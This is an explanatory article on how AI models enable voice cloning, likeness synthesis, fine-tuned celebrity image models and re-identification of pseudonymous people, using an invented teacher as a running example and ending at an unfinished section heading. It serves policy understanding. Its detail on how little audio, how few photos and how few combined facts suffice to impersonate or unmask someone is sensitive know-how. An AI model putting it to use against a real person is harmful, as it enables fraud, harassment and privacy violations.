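# When AI models trained on public data can target individual people: voice cloning, likeness synthesis, dossiers and the mosaic theory

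## What does it mean for an AI model to be able to target a person?

A person-targeted capability is an AI model's ability to produce content about, or imitating, one identifiable person. The three main forms are voice cloning, which generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person; likeness synthesis, which generates images or video of such a person; and dossier building, which collects and links scattered information about one person into a single profile. Developers train the models behind all three largely on recordings, photographs and text that anyone can find online, and most of these items are harmless on their own. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether to regulate the training data, what the trained model can do, or both.

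These abilities were causing problems well before the current models. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), Lee, Yang and colleagues reviewed 321 privacy incidents involving AI products and judged that the AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of them. In one, people used a text-to-speech tool called Prime Voice AI to make celebrities' voices say racist things. The incidents date from 2012 to 2023 and come from a database that journalists curate, so the count reflects what reached the news and is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

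Celebrities have hours of recordings and thousands of photographs in circulation. Most people have far less, and it is less obvious what a model could do with it. Carol Whitby, an invented private person, teaches at a secondary school in a city of a million people. She was once a guest on a local gardening podcast for twelve minutes. Four photographs online show her face, two of them on the school's website. For six years she has posted on a dog owners' forum as "mossyboots", where she has mentioned, months apart, her job, her age, her whippet and the part of town where she walks it. She has also complained there at length about her headteacher. Her name doesn't appear anywhere on the forum. Someone who wished her harm might want to fake a phone message in her voice, fake a picture of her in a place she has never been, or link her name to the complaints.

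### Training, fine-tuning and time of use

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer's software gives the model an example with something missing, such as the next word of a sentence or the clean version of a noisy picture. It measures how far the model's guess is from the real answer, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this with more examples, many millions of times.

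Large models are usually trained in stages. Pre-training on a huge general dataset comes first and gives the model most of its skill. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a small extra dataset, such as a company's customer-service transcripts or thirty photographs of one woman.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is being used. A question, document or sound clip that the user supplies becomes part of the model's input and shapes that one output. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, describes this as a way of adapting a model's behaviour without modifying its parameters. A reference sample is a clip, photograph or text of the target that the user supplies at the time of use. Carol's podcast clip could serve as one even if no developer had ever come across the podcast. Training and use overlap when the user fine-tunes the model.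 Thirty photographs of Carol would then be both reference material and training data.

### Three routes from public data to Carol

The simplest way a model can target a person is by memorisation, which means storing a specific piece of training content and later reproducing it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy in language models, describes the model in this role as a data store. In a clear case from Lee and colleagues' collection, the chatbot Lee Luda was trained on real text conversations and gave out names, nicknames and home addresses of the people who had written them.

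Carol's risk from memorisation depends on how often the text is repeated in training. Mireshghallah and Li see little danger for text that appeared fewer than four times in pre-training, because developers make few passes over such large and varied datasets. They take fine-tuning more seriously because its datasets are small and the model goes over them more often. Their paper is a polemic against a research field that, by their count of 1,322 papers, spends nearly half its effort on memorisation, so readers may want to be slightly more cautious about pre-training than they are. On their account, a model is unlikely to memorise a single podcast transcript but more likely to memorise a forum's whole archive if it is used for fine-tuning.

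A model might also combine facts that appear only in separate training documents. Suppose the podcast's web page gives Carol's full name and mentions that she keeps a whippet called Biscuit, while mossyboots has posted about a whippet called Biscuit and about a dreadful headteacher. Neither page says that Carol wrote the complaints. If a model trained on both pages answered "Carol Whitby" when asked who mossyboots was, with neither page in the prompt and no search tool, it would have inferred the answer from facts spread across its training data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. It differs from memorisation because no sentence in the training data states the answer. Whether models do this with real private people has to be tested, and Mireshghallah and Li's taxonomy has no separate category for it.

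The remaining route works even if the training data contains nothing about Carol. The model learns a general skill from other people's data, and the user supplies the material about the target. A speech model that has learned from many strangers how voices differ can use the podcast clip as its reference sample, and an image model can use the school photographs. For dossiers, the skill is reading, searching and comparing, and the material comes from text the user pastes or from a web search. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web at length before answering, found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often use a pet's name as a password-recovery question. Deanonymisation, the linking of a pseudonymous account to a real person, works in much the same way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with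 LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran it automatically for between one and four dollars a profile.

Each route calls for a different remedy. A developer can address memorisation by deleting or de-duplicating Carol's text before training, or by filtering the model's output afterwards. If training could link her podcast page to her forum posts, somebody would have to notice beforehand that the two unremarkable pages fit together, or question the finished model to find out what it had linked. If the model has only a general skill, the possible remedies are to regulate its use or remove the source pages from the web. Rules could require proof of consent before a service accepts a voice sample, limit searches about private people, or penalise whoever makes the clone.

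Some of these belong to training-data governance, the rules on what developers may collect and train on. Others belong to capability governance, the rules on what a model may be able to do, who may use that ability and for what. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues for extending regulation to capabilities because a person can correct or delete a piece of data but has no similar control over a model's ability to infer.

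### The arithmetic of aggregation

Mossyboots has revealed four ordinary facts. The frequencies below are made up but plausible. Each row's count is the previous count times the share of people the new fact fits.

| What the posts reveal | Share of people it fits | Expected number left in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | all | 1,000,000 |
| Works as a teacher | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Is a woman in her forties | 1 in 20 | 500 |
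| Owns a whippet | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| Lives in the northern district | 1 in 10 | 0.25 |

A quarter of a person means that a city of this size would contain, on average, 0.25 residents who fit all four facts. Since we know Carol exists, the useful number is how many *other* people fit, which is also about 0.25. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the general formula. If a combination of facts fits any one person with probability *p*, and the population is *n*, the chance that a known match is the only one is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Here *p* is 1 in 4,000,000 and *n* is 1,000,000, which gives about 78%. A searcher who lists everybody who fits and picks one at random has a higher chance of finding Carol, about 88%, because the guess is sometimes right even when someone else also fits.

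The chance that Carol is the only match stays low for the first few facts, then rises quickly. It is about 8% after three facts, and adding her district, which she shares with 100,000 people, raises it to 78%. A fifth fact that fits one person in ten, say that she cycles to work, would raise it to nearly 98%. Knowing her city also narrowed the search considerably, since her job, age band and whippet would match about 150 people across a country of 60 million.

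This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, so that whippets are as common among teachers in their forties as among everyone else, but such facts rarely are. Teaching employs more women than men in many places, teachers may live near their schools, and the choice of dog depends on the size of the house. If one teacher in eight were a woman in her forties, instead of one in twenty, the expected number of other matches would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, and the chance that Carol is the only match would drop to 54%. When facts seldom occur together, a person is easier to single out than the calculation suggests. Rocher and colleagues give the invented example of a man with breast cancer. Multiplying the share of men by the share of people with the disease greatly overstates how many such men there are.

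Their method estimates how common each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. They applied it to a well-known case in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by his postal code, birth date and sex. They estimated that the match had a 77% chance of being correct based on those three facts, and that the chance would have been 99.8% if the records had also shown that Weld had five children.

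Census data suggest that sex, postal code and date of birth are together enough to single out most Americans. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed that two sexes, five postal codes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, for a voter list of only 54,805 people. Nationally, the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports, from 1990 census data, that these three facts probably single out 87% of people. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63%, so any single percentage should be treated as rough. In a small enough area, age in years can be enough without a full date of birth. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that 44% of Americans have a combination of sex and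 age that nobody else in their census block shares.

Even if only one person matches the facts, identifying that person still requires a source that ties the facts to a name, as the voter list did for Weld and the podcast page might for Carol. The facts may also be wrong or out of date, since forum posters lie, joke and move house. One false fact can rule out the right person and leave a stranger as the only match.

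### Why "public" does not settle "harmless"

The mosaic theory is the view that pieces of information that are harmless or unprotected individually can be harmful or protected when combined. It began in American national-security law as a reason to withhold pieces of unclassified information, and courts have since argued over it in cases about police surveillance.

The nearest idea in privacy scholarship is what the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls aggregation. In *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'*, Solove (2011) imagines someone who buys a book about cancer and, separately, a wig. Neither purchase reveals much on its own, but together they suggest chemotherapy. The buyer may not mind people knowing this, but would want to choose whether to tell them. The harm comes from revealing a new fact that neither shop had. Solove also warns that combined data can mislead, since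 a person who buys several books on making methamphetamine may be writing a novel. A dossier on Carol could therefore harm her even if it were wrong.

Aggregation also explains why nobody seems to be at fault. The podcast host, the school and the forum each published something reasonable. *Data Protection's Composition Problem* describes how data protection focuses almost entirely on individual data processors and overlooks the risk that builds up across their separate releases. The idea of aggregation lacks a threshold for how much combining is too much. María Angel and Ryan Calo have made a similar but broader complaint about Solove's whole taxonomy of privacy problems, which they say gives no useful test of what counts as a privacy problem. Solove (2026) replies that privacy is many things that resemble one another without sharing a single essence.

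In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposes that gathering and passing on information should respect the norms of the context in which people shared it. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that one sort of norm covers what is appropriate to reveal. For example, a patient tells the doctor about a physical condition but has no reason to mention a salary. Another sort covers who may receive the information. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* contrasts a doctor who shares health records with another doctor, which bothers few people, with one who sells them to a marketing company. On this view, Carol shared her forum posts with other dog owners under the forum's norms, and moving them into a file under her real name breaks those norms even though anyone could see the posts.

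Calling information "public" obscures this difference. *The Great Scrape*, an article on the mass collection of web data, distinguishes three meanings of the word: many people can in fact see the information, an authority has designated it as open, or it is merely "not private". The third meaning assumes the point in dispute. Carol's podcast is public in the first sense, to a few hundred gardeners.

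Of the two theories, contextual integrity applies better to Carol's voice. Cloning it might take just that one clip, so there is hardly any data about her to aggregate, and Solove's example of the book and the wig doesn't help much. Contextual integrity applies because she spoke to people who wanted advice about compost and did not offer her voice for impersonation. But that norm is partly a reconstruction, since she and the host had probably never thought about what a stranger might do with twelve minutes of her speech when they recorded it.

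## How can a model trained on strangers' recordings copy a voice it has never heard?

Carol's podcast clip can serve as a reference sample because speech models can separate what a person says from how that person's voice sounds. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system made of three separately trained networks. The first summarises a voice, the second turns text into a description of how that voice would sound saying it, and the third turns the description into audio.

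### Summarising a voice as numbers

The summarising network, or speaker encoder, never produces speech. Jia and colleagues trained it to tell speakers apart, using 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people making voice searches. The recordings had no transcripts, only an anonymous code for each speaker. For each recording the encoder outputs 256 numbers. Training adjusts its parameters so that recordings of one person get similar numbers and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. People say different things each time, with different noise behind them, so the encoder does well only if its numbers reflect what stays the same about the speaker. The resulting list is an identity embedding. (Face recognition systems compute similar lists from photographs.)

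The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. To calculate it, multiply the two lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the length of one arrow times the length of the other. Suppose an encoder used three numbers instead of 256:

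| Recording | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the podcast clip |
|---|---|---|
| Carol on the podcast | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Carol at a school assembly | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| A colleague at the same assembly | (−2, 2, 1) | 0.11 |

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and all of these arrows have length 3. For Carol's two recordings, the products are 4, 2 and 2. They add up to 8, which divided by 3 × 3 is 0.89. For the colleague, the products are −4, 4 and 1. They add up to 1, which divided by 9 is 0.11. In a real embedding, the individual numbers rarely have a plain meaning such as pitch or age, because nobody chooses what they stand for.

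### Generating speech from the summary

Jia and colleagues then trained the speech generator on recordings with transcripts, including a set of audiobooks read by about 1,200 people. They gave the generator each recording's embedding and transcript, and it had to produce the recording's spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A transcript doesn't show whether the reader has a deep voice or speaks quickly, so the generator could match the recording only by using the embedding. After training on enough readers, it had learned the general relationship between embeddings and sound.

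Copying a new voice then takes no further training. The encoder turns a clip of the person into 256 numbers, and the generator uses them to produce speech in that person's voice. In one test, listeners compared the clones with real recordings and rated how alike the speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.85 with one second of reference speech and 3.31 with three seconds. Longer clips did not raise the score.

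Jia and colleagues also skipped the encoder and gave the generator random embeddings. It produced natural-sounding speech in invented voices, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.25 to the nearest speaker in the training data. This is good evidence that the system had learned a range of possible voices rather than just replaying stored ones.

### How many strangers does it take?

To see how much the encoder's training data mattered, Jia and colleagues trained it on five collections of recordings and used each version to clone the voices of people the system had never encountered. Besides collecting listeners' ratings, they measured how often a separate speaker-verification program made mistakes when matching the clones to the real people. Its threshold was set so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common. With real recordings, its error rate was 0.93%.

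| Speakers in the encoder's training data | Numbers in the embedding | Similarity rating (1 to 5) | Verification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (clean audiobooks) | 64 | 2.23 | 16.60% |
| 1,200 (other audiobooks) | 64 | 2.27 | 15.32% |
| 2,400 (audiobooks and celebrities) | 256 | 2.43 | 11.95% |
| 8,400 (audiobooks and more celebrities) | 256 | 2.54 | 10.14% |
| 18,000 (voice search) | 256 | 3.03 | 5.08% |

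The clones improved with each increase in the number of speakers, but other things changed too. The embedding grew from 64 numbers to 256 between the second and third rows. The last row has a different source and far more recordings, 36 million against about 1.2 million celebrity clips plus the audiobooks. The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison, and between them the number of speakers more than tripled while the error fell by less than two percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cloning needs large and varied data than that it needs any particular number of speakers.

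In 2018, clones still sounded more like the target when the target was in the training data. On a set of clean studio recordings, listeners rated similarity at 4.22 for clones of people in the generator's training data and 3.28 for clones of new people.

Five years later, a Microsoft system called VALL-E copied the voices of 108 people more closely than an earlier system, YourTTS, even though YourTTS had trained on 97 of them and VALL-E on none. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the test in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers. With three seconds of reference speech, VALL-E's clones had a similarity of 0.382 to the real voices, and YourTTS's had 0.357. With ten seconds, the gap widened to 0.484 against 0.394. The test doesn't isolate the effect of training on the target,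 because VALL-E also had a different design and far more data, but it does show that a system can make up for not having trained on the target.

VALL-E continues a recording the way a language model continues a text, without a separate speaker encoder. Compression software turns each second of sound into 75 steps of eight codes, so a three-second clip becomes 1,800 codes. During training, the model predicts codes from the written words and the codes that came before. Recordings seldom change speaker halfway through, so a good prediction carries on in the same voice. To clone someone, the user supplies a clip, its transcript and some new text, and the model continues as if the same person were still talking. When Wang and colleagues withheld the clip from the part of the model that starts this process, similarity to the speaker dropped from 0.585 to 0.236 while the rate of wrong words stayed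 at 5.9%, so most of the speaker's identity was coming from the clip.

VALL-E did worse on people with varied accents, which Wang and colleagues attributed to too few such speakers in the audiobooks. A model may not need to train on Carol's own recordings, but it will probably copy her better if it has trained on people who talk like her.

### What current systems need and achieve

Training sets have since grown about a hundredfold. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of openly released models trained on more than 5 million hours of speech. It reports that, in ten languages, their output sounded more like the target speaker than that of commercial systems from MiniMax and ElevenLabs. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues trained the model in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) on 6.1 million hours from public and private collections, nearly 700 years of continuous sound. Their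 model is small enough to generate speech in real time on a phone, and anyone can download it.

ZONOS3-Mini, a free model that runs on a phone, can work from the clip itself, as VALL-E does, or from an embedding of 192 numbers that a separately trained encoder computes, much as in the 2018 design. The embedding gives closer copies, particularly from recordings made outside a studio. On clean recordings in four languages, it scored 83.1 out of 100 for similarity, about level with two closed commercial systems, ElevenLabs v4 (82.9) and Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (85.0). ElevenLabs v4 got fewer words wrong, especially with everyday recordings (3.0% against 5.0%).

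These similarity scores are easy to misread. Across all the languages that Clark and colleagues tested, pairs of real recordings of the same person scored 73.8 and ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2, but a clone can't really sound more like a person than that person does. One likely reason for the gap is that a clone copies a single clip, including its mood and microphone, while people sound different from day to day. Another is that the last stage of ZONOS3-Mini's training partly rewarded high scores on the same similarity measure. Scores from different encoders also aren't comparable. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used another encoder to match each speaker with the most similar of 219 other people, and these pairs of different people averaged 0.6. Jia and colleagues' clones scored only a little above 0.6 against their targets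 on a different encoder. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and three other systems and found that automatic measures ranked them differently than human listeners did.

The length of clip these systems need depends on their design. Rakt (2026), in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes*, reports that ElevenLabs v4 clones a voice from ten seconds of audio. Google asks Gemini 3.8 users for 30 seconds and a consent check, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' similarity ratings rose only from 3.87 to 4.03 as the clip grew from two seconds to eight, and the last two seconds added almost nothing. Other designs gain from more speech. In a test on 30 speakers in *RSE-TTS* (2026), similarity to a separate real recording rose from 0.378 with about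 three seconds to 0.569 with 24.

Poor recordings cause more trouble than short ones. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish system, reports that loud background noise in the clip made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words. Carol's twelve minutes contain 72 ten-second stretches, and someone cloning her voice would need only one in which she speaks clearly and the host is quiet.

### Taking Carol out of the training data

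Deleting the podcast from a developer's training set would do very little to prevent cloning, because the user supplies the recording of the voice to copy. Carol's twelve minutes would be a tiny part of millions of hours, and the model's ability to clone voices comes from the variety of the whole training set.

It also doesn't help much if a developer leaves cloning out of a model, because others may be able to add it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes adding the ability to an existing model that generates video with sound, using one extra layer. With that system, the cloned voice's similarity to the original levelled off once the sample clip reached four seconds.

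A restriction on training data would have to cover a large share of speakers before it made clones noticeably worse, and it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool and ran two listening experiments. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for all pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs containing a real clip and its clone, and 11% of pairs from two similar-sounding people. In the second, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

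At those rates, a listener's suspicions would be unreliable in daily life. If one voice message in a hundred were a clone, a listener with this accuracy would flag about 33 of the 100 as fake, and on average fewer than one of those 33 would be the clone. Listeners seem to detect clones better when the speech is longer and less scripted. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although the unscripted clips also tended to be longer.

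Listeners did even worse in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty people heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 speakers, each reading one sentence. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. Another 50 listeners heard the same clips mixed with AI voices that weren't modelled on a specific person. They judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human, but only 39% of the other AI voices. Copying a real person evidently makes an artificial voice more convincing. The test was hard, though, because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, and these may help a voice sound human.

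The clones came from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs' software, so listeners may do worse against current systems than these results suggest. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), a short course of training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their judgements.

The listeners in Barrington's and Lavan's experiments were judging strangers' voices. Carol's sister knows Carol's voice well, which should help her spot a clone. But she would hear it over a phone line, perhaps while frightened, and with no reason to expect a test.

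### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant paid $150 for the audio and that its maker used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

The best official figures on ordinary fraud come from the FBI, whose report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count cases involving AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Very little of this can be traced to cloned voices. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams made up $632 million of it. "Distress scams", in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative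 in trouble, came to just over $5 million, or 0.6%. Businesses lost about $30 million more to fake payment requests that used AI-written emails, cloned voices or both. Even if all of those requests had used cloned voices, the two categories together would be about 4% of the AI total. Some investment scams probably used cloned voices too, for instance in fake celebrity videos, but the breakdown doesn't count them separately.

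The count covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, so it depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reasonably treats the total as a minimum, because many victims never report a fraud and a good clone convinces them that they heard the real person. But some victims may also blame AI wrongly. Criminals were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice, relying on panic and poor phone connections, and Barrington's listeners mistook a third of real voices for AI. The figures show that criminals use cloned voices, but not how much cloning adds to frauds that would have happened anyway.

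### Giving people back their voices

Cloning from a short clip is also valuable to people who have lost their speech through illness, because it lets them communicate through a speech device in something close to their own voice instead of a standard one. Jia and colleagues named this use in 2018 and pointed out that such people cannot record the many new examples that older methods required. They also mentioned translation that keeps the speaker's voice in another language.

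A patient who can no longer speak may have only old voicemails, family videos or, like Carol, a podcast. A system that can restore a voice from such limited recordings can also copy it for a stranger who finds them online. Requiring longer or better recordings to prevent this would shut out some of the patients who need the system most. Requiring a newly spoken statement of consent would shut out anyone who can no longer speak, unless the provider could check their identity another way.

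## How do image and video models learn to show a particular person?

Image models can copy a face from a single photograph, much as speech models can copy a voice from a short clip. They can also learn to associate a face with a name, because their training pictures usually come with captions. Anyone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune a model to show that person.

### From noise to a picture

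Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the developer's software takes a captioned picture, mixes in a random amount of noise, and has the model estimate that noise. The software made the noise itself, so it knows the right answer and can adjust the model's parameters accordingly. For each pixel, the usual recipe is:

noisy value = *a* × original value + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

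Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise for it is −0.5, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8. The noisy value is 0.48 − 0.40, or 0.08. If the model estimates the noise correctly, the software can subtract the −0.40 and divide by 0.6 to recover 0.8. An estimate of −0.4 would give 0.67. The model can't work out the noise from one pixel alone, so it has to use the surrounding pixels and the caption. If the caption mentions a whippet, a faint grey curve is more likely to be a dog's back.

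Generating a new picture uses the same skill, without an original underneath:

1. The software fills a canvas with random noise and converts the user's prompt into numbers.
2. The model estimates the noise, as if the canvas were a noisy photograph of whatever the prompt describes.
3. The software removes a little of that noise.
4. It repeats the last two steps, often dozens of times, until the picture is clean.

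The early rounds settle the layout and the later ones add detail such as fur. A different starting canvas gives a different picture for the same prompt. Video models clean many frames together, which helps a face stay the same from one frame to the next. Some image generators instead produce a picture piece by piece, as language models produce text, but they can learn a face in the same ways.

### Fame in the training data

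A model can show a famous person from the name alone if enough of its training pictures had that name in the caption. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures this takes. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion because anyone can download the models and their training pictures were public. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated how many training pictures showed each person, then generated 1,000 images per person. They compared the generated faces with the real ones using identity embeddings, which summarize a face much as speech models summarize a voice.

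The likeness was close to zero for people with few photographs in the training collection and rose sharply above a threshold. In two of the versions, the threshold was 364 photographs for celebrities and 234 for politicians. In the third, trained on a larger collection, it was 527 for celebrities and 369 for politicians. The smaller collection had 2.3 billion pictures, so 364 photographs are about one in every six million.

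Politicians probably needed fewer photographs because they more often appear alone. The training data had 706 photographs of the television personality Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six, and the model's pictures did not look like her. The model produced a good likeness of the actor Thandiwe Newton, although Verma and colleagues at first counted only 172 photographs of her. They then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie", which explained the apparent exception.

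These numbers come from comparing different people in finished models. A cleaner experiment would train new models with varying numbers of photographs of the same person, which Verma and colleagues estimated would cost around $10 million. They checked their method against the judgement of 15 people, who agreed with it 82.5% of the time about whether a celebrity was recognisable. All three models date from 2022, and the threshold may differ in newer ones.

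Carol has four photographs online, and their captions may not name her, so a model like these would draw someone who doesn't look like her if asked for "Carol Whitby".

### Adding a person by fine-tuning

Two methods published in August 2022 showed that a user could add a person or object to a trained model with about three to five photographs. Textual inversion leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a new "word", represented by numbers as ordinary words are in the model. It adjusts those numbers until prompts containing the word produce pictures like the photographs. DreamBooth changes the model's parameters so that a rarely used word comes to stand for the subject. It usually gives a closer likeness, but if the subject is a woman, the model may start to give every woman her face. To prevent this, DreamBooth also trains the model on pictures of other women that it generated before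 the fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduced the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Models store many of their parameters in large grids of numbers. A 3,000 by 3,000 grid has 9 million. LoRA leaves this grid unchanged and trains two thin strips, one 3,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,000. Multiplying the strips gives a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original, but the strips contain only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. One person can therefore make a small file that thousands of others download and attach to the same base model.

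In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied Civitai, a website for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, its users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times in total. Four in five of these models were LoRA files. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one a man, and two mixed groups. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the uploaders had shared just one.

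Hawkins and colleagues also reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model family, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, excluding those that few people used. About 2,000 variants were designed to show an identifiable person, making up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of these 2,000, 96% showed women. Some model descriptions mentioned training on as few as 20 images.

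The study generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so it doesn't show how good the likenesses were or what people did with them. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to use that tag. A public catalogue will also contain mostly famous people, because few strangers want a model of Carol, and someone who made one could keep it on their own computer. Even so, one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The numbers predate Civitai's ban on content depicting real people, for which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report from May 2025.

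### Supplying a face at the time of use

An image model can now produce a recognisable likeness of a person without being fine-tuned on them. A developer can use photographs of many people to train an extra component that feeds an identity embedding into the model along with the prompt. The model learns to take the face from the embedding, as speech generators do with a voice. A user can then generate a likeness from one photograph of somebody who was not in the training data.

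Many current image editors take a whole photograph and an instruction as input. Someone could upload Carol's school portrait and ask for a picture of her collecting a trophy at a dog show. The editor would keep her face and generate the rest. The portrait doesn't show how she stands or what the back of her head looks like, so the model would fill these in from what it had learned about other people. Video models can also start from a still picture, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes openly available ones that turn a single photograph into a short clip.

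| How the model comes to show the person | Photographs of that person | When the model receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Fame | Roughly 230 to 530, captioned with the name (2022 models) | Original training |
| Fine-tuning | Often 3 to 30 | Extra training by a user |
| Face supplied at the time of use | One | With the prompt |

### Combining things learned separately

Carol's trophy picture would be new, but the model was trained on many images of trophies, dog shows and women in their forties. Researchers call the ability to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways compositional generalisation, or concept composition.

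In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a model on pictures of coloured shapes. The pictures included circles and triangles, red and blue shapes, and large and small ones, but no small blue triangles. The model still learned to draw them, after it had mastered the kinds of shapes it had seen and the simpler new combinations.

Okawa and colleagues think such combinations arrive late because the model needs all of the component skills at once. If it has an independent chance *p* of learning each skill at each training step, the chance that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With three skills and a 5% chance per step, the model has a 64% chance of knowing a given skill after 20 steps but only a 26% chance of knowing all three. After 60 steps, these chances are 95% and 87%. Real skills are unlikely to be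 this independent, but the calculation shows how a safety test on a half-trained model could miss a combination that the finished model handles easily.

Image models can't always combine learned concepts in new ways. Stable Diffusion could draw lizards and goldfish in colours that they don't have in nature, but when Okawa and colleagues prompted it for pandas in new colours, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. The researchers suspect that its training images didn't show pandas varying in colour.

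A more recent experiment supports this explanation. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on some of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours. Models trained on three quarters of the pairings got all the others right. For a fixed number of training pictures, showing more pairings helped, but showing more examples of each did not. Models had more trouble when they had to draw a given number of a given shape. Even after training on three quarters of these combinations, they got the shape right only 10% of the time in new ones.

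The models were also much better at combining features they had seen than at going beyond them. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could generate circles with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far this applies to photographs. If it does, models should combine features relatively well in pictures of people, because large training sets show many different people in many clothes, poses and places.

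This is also why child-safety organisations look beyond illegal images when they give advice on training data. Thorn (2024), a group that works against child sexual abuse, reported on commitments by AI companies to keep abuse material out of their datasets. The commitments include a warning that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children to produce abuse images of a kind that was never in their training data. In a review a year later, Thorn called removing abuse material insufficient for this reason. It advises developers to separate depictions of children from adult sexual material in image, video and audio datasets. A general-purpose model needs to be able to depict children, so its developers would have to leave out the adult material.

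Researchers can't simply test this combination, since making such images is a crime in many countries. The case for separation therefore rests partly on experiments with harmless subjects, in which models often combine concepts, but not reliably. That is enough to justify the precaution, because developers have no good way to know in advance that this combination will fail.

### Grok and the pictures on X

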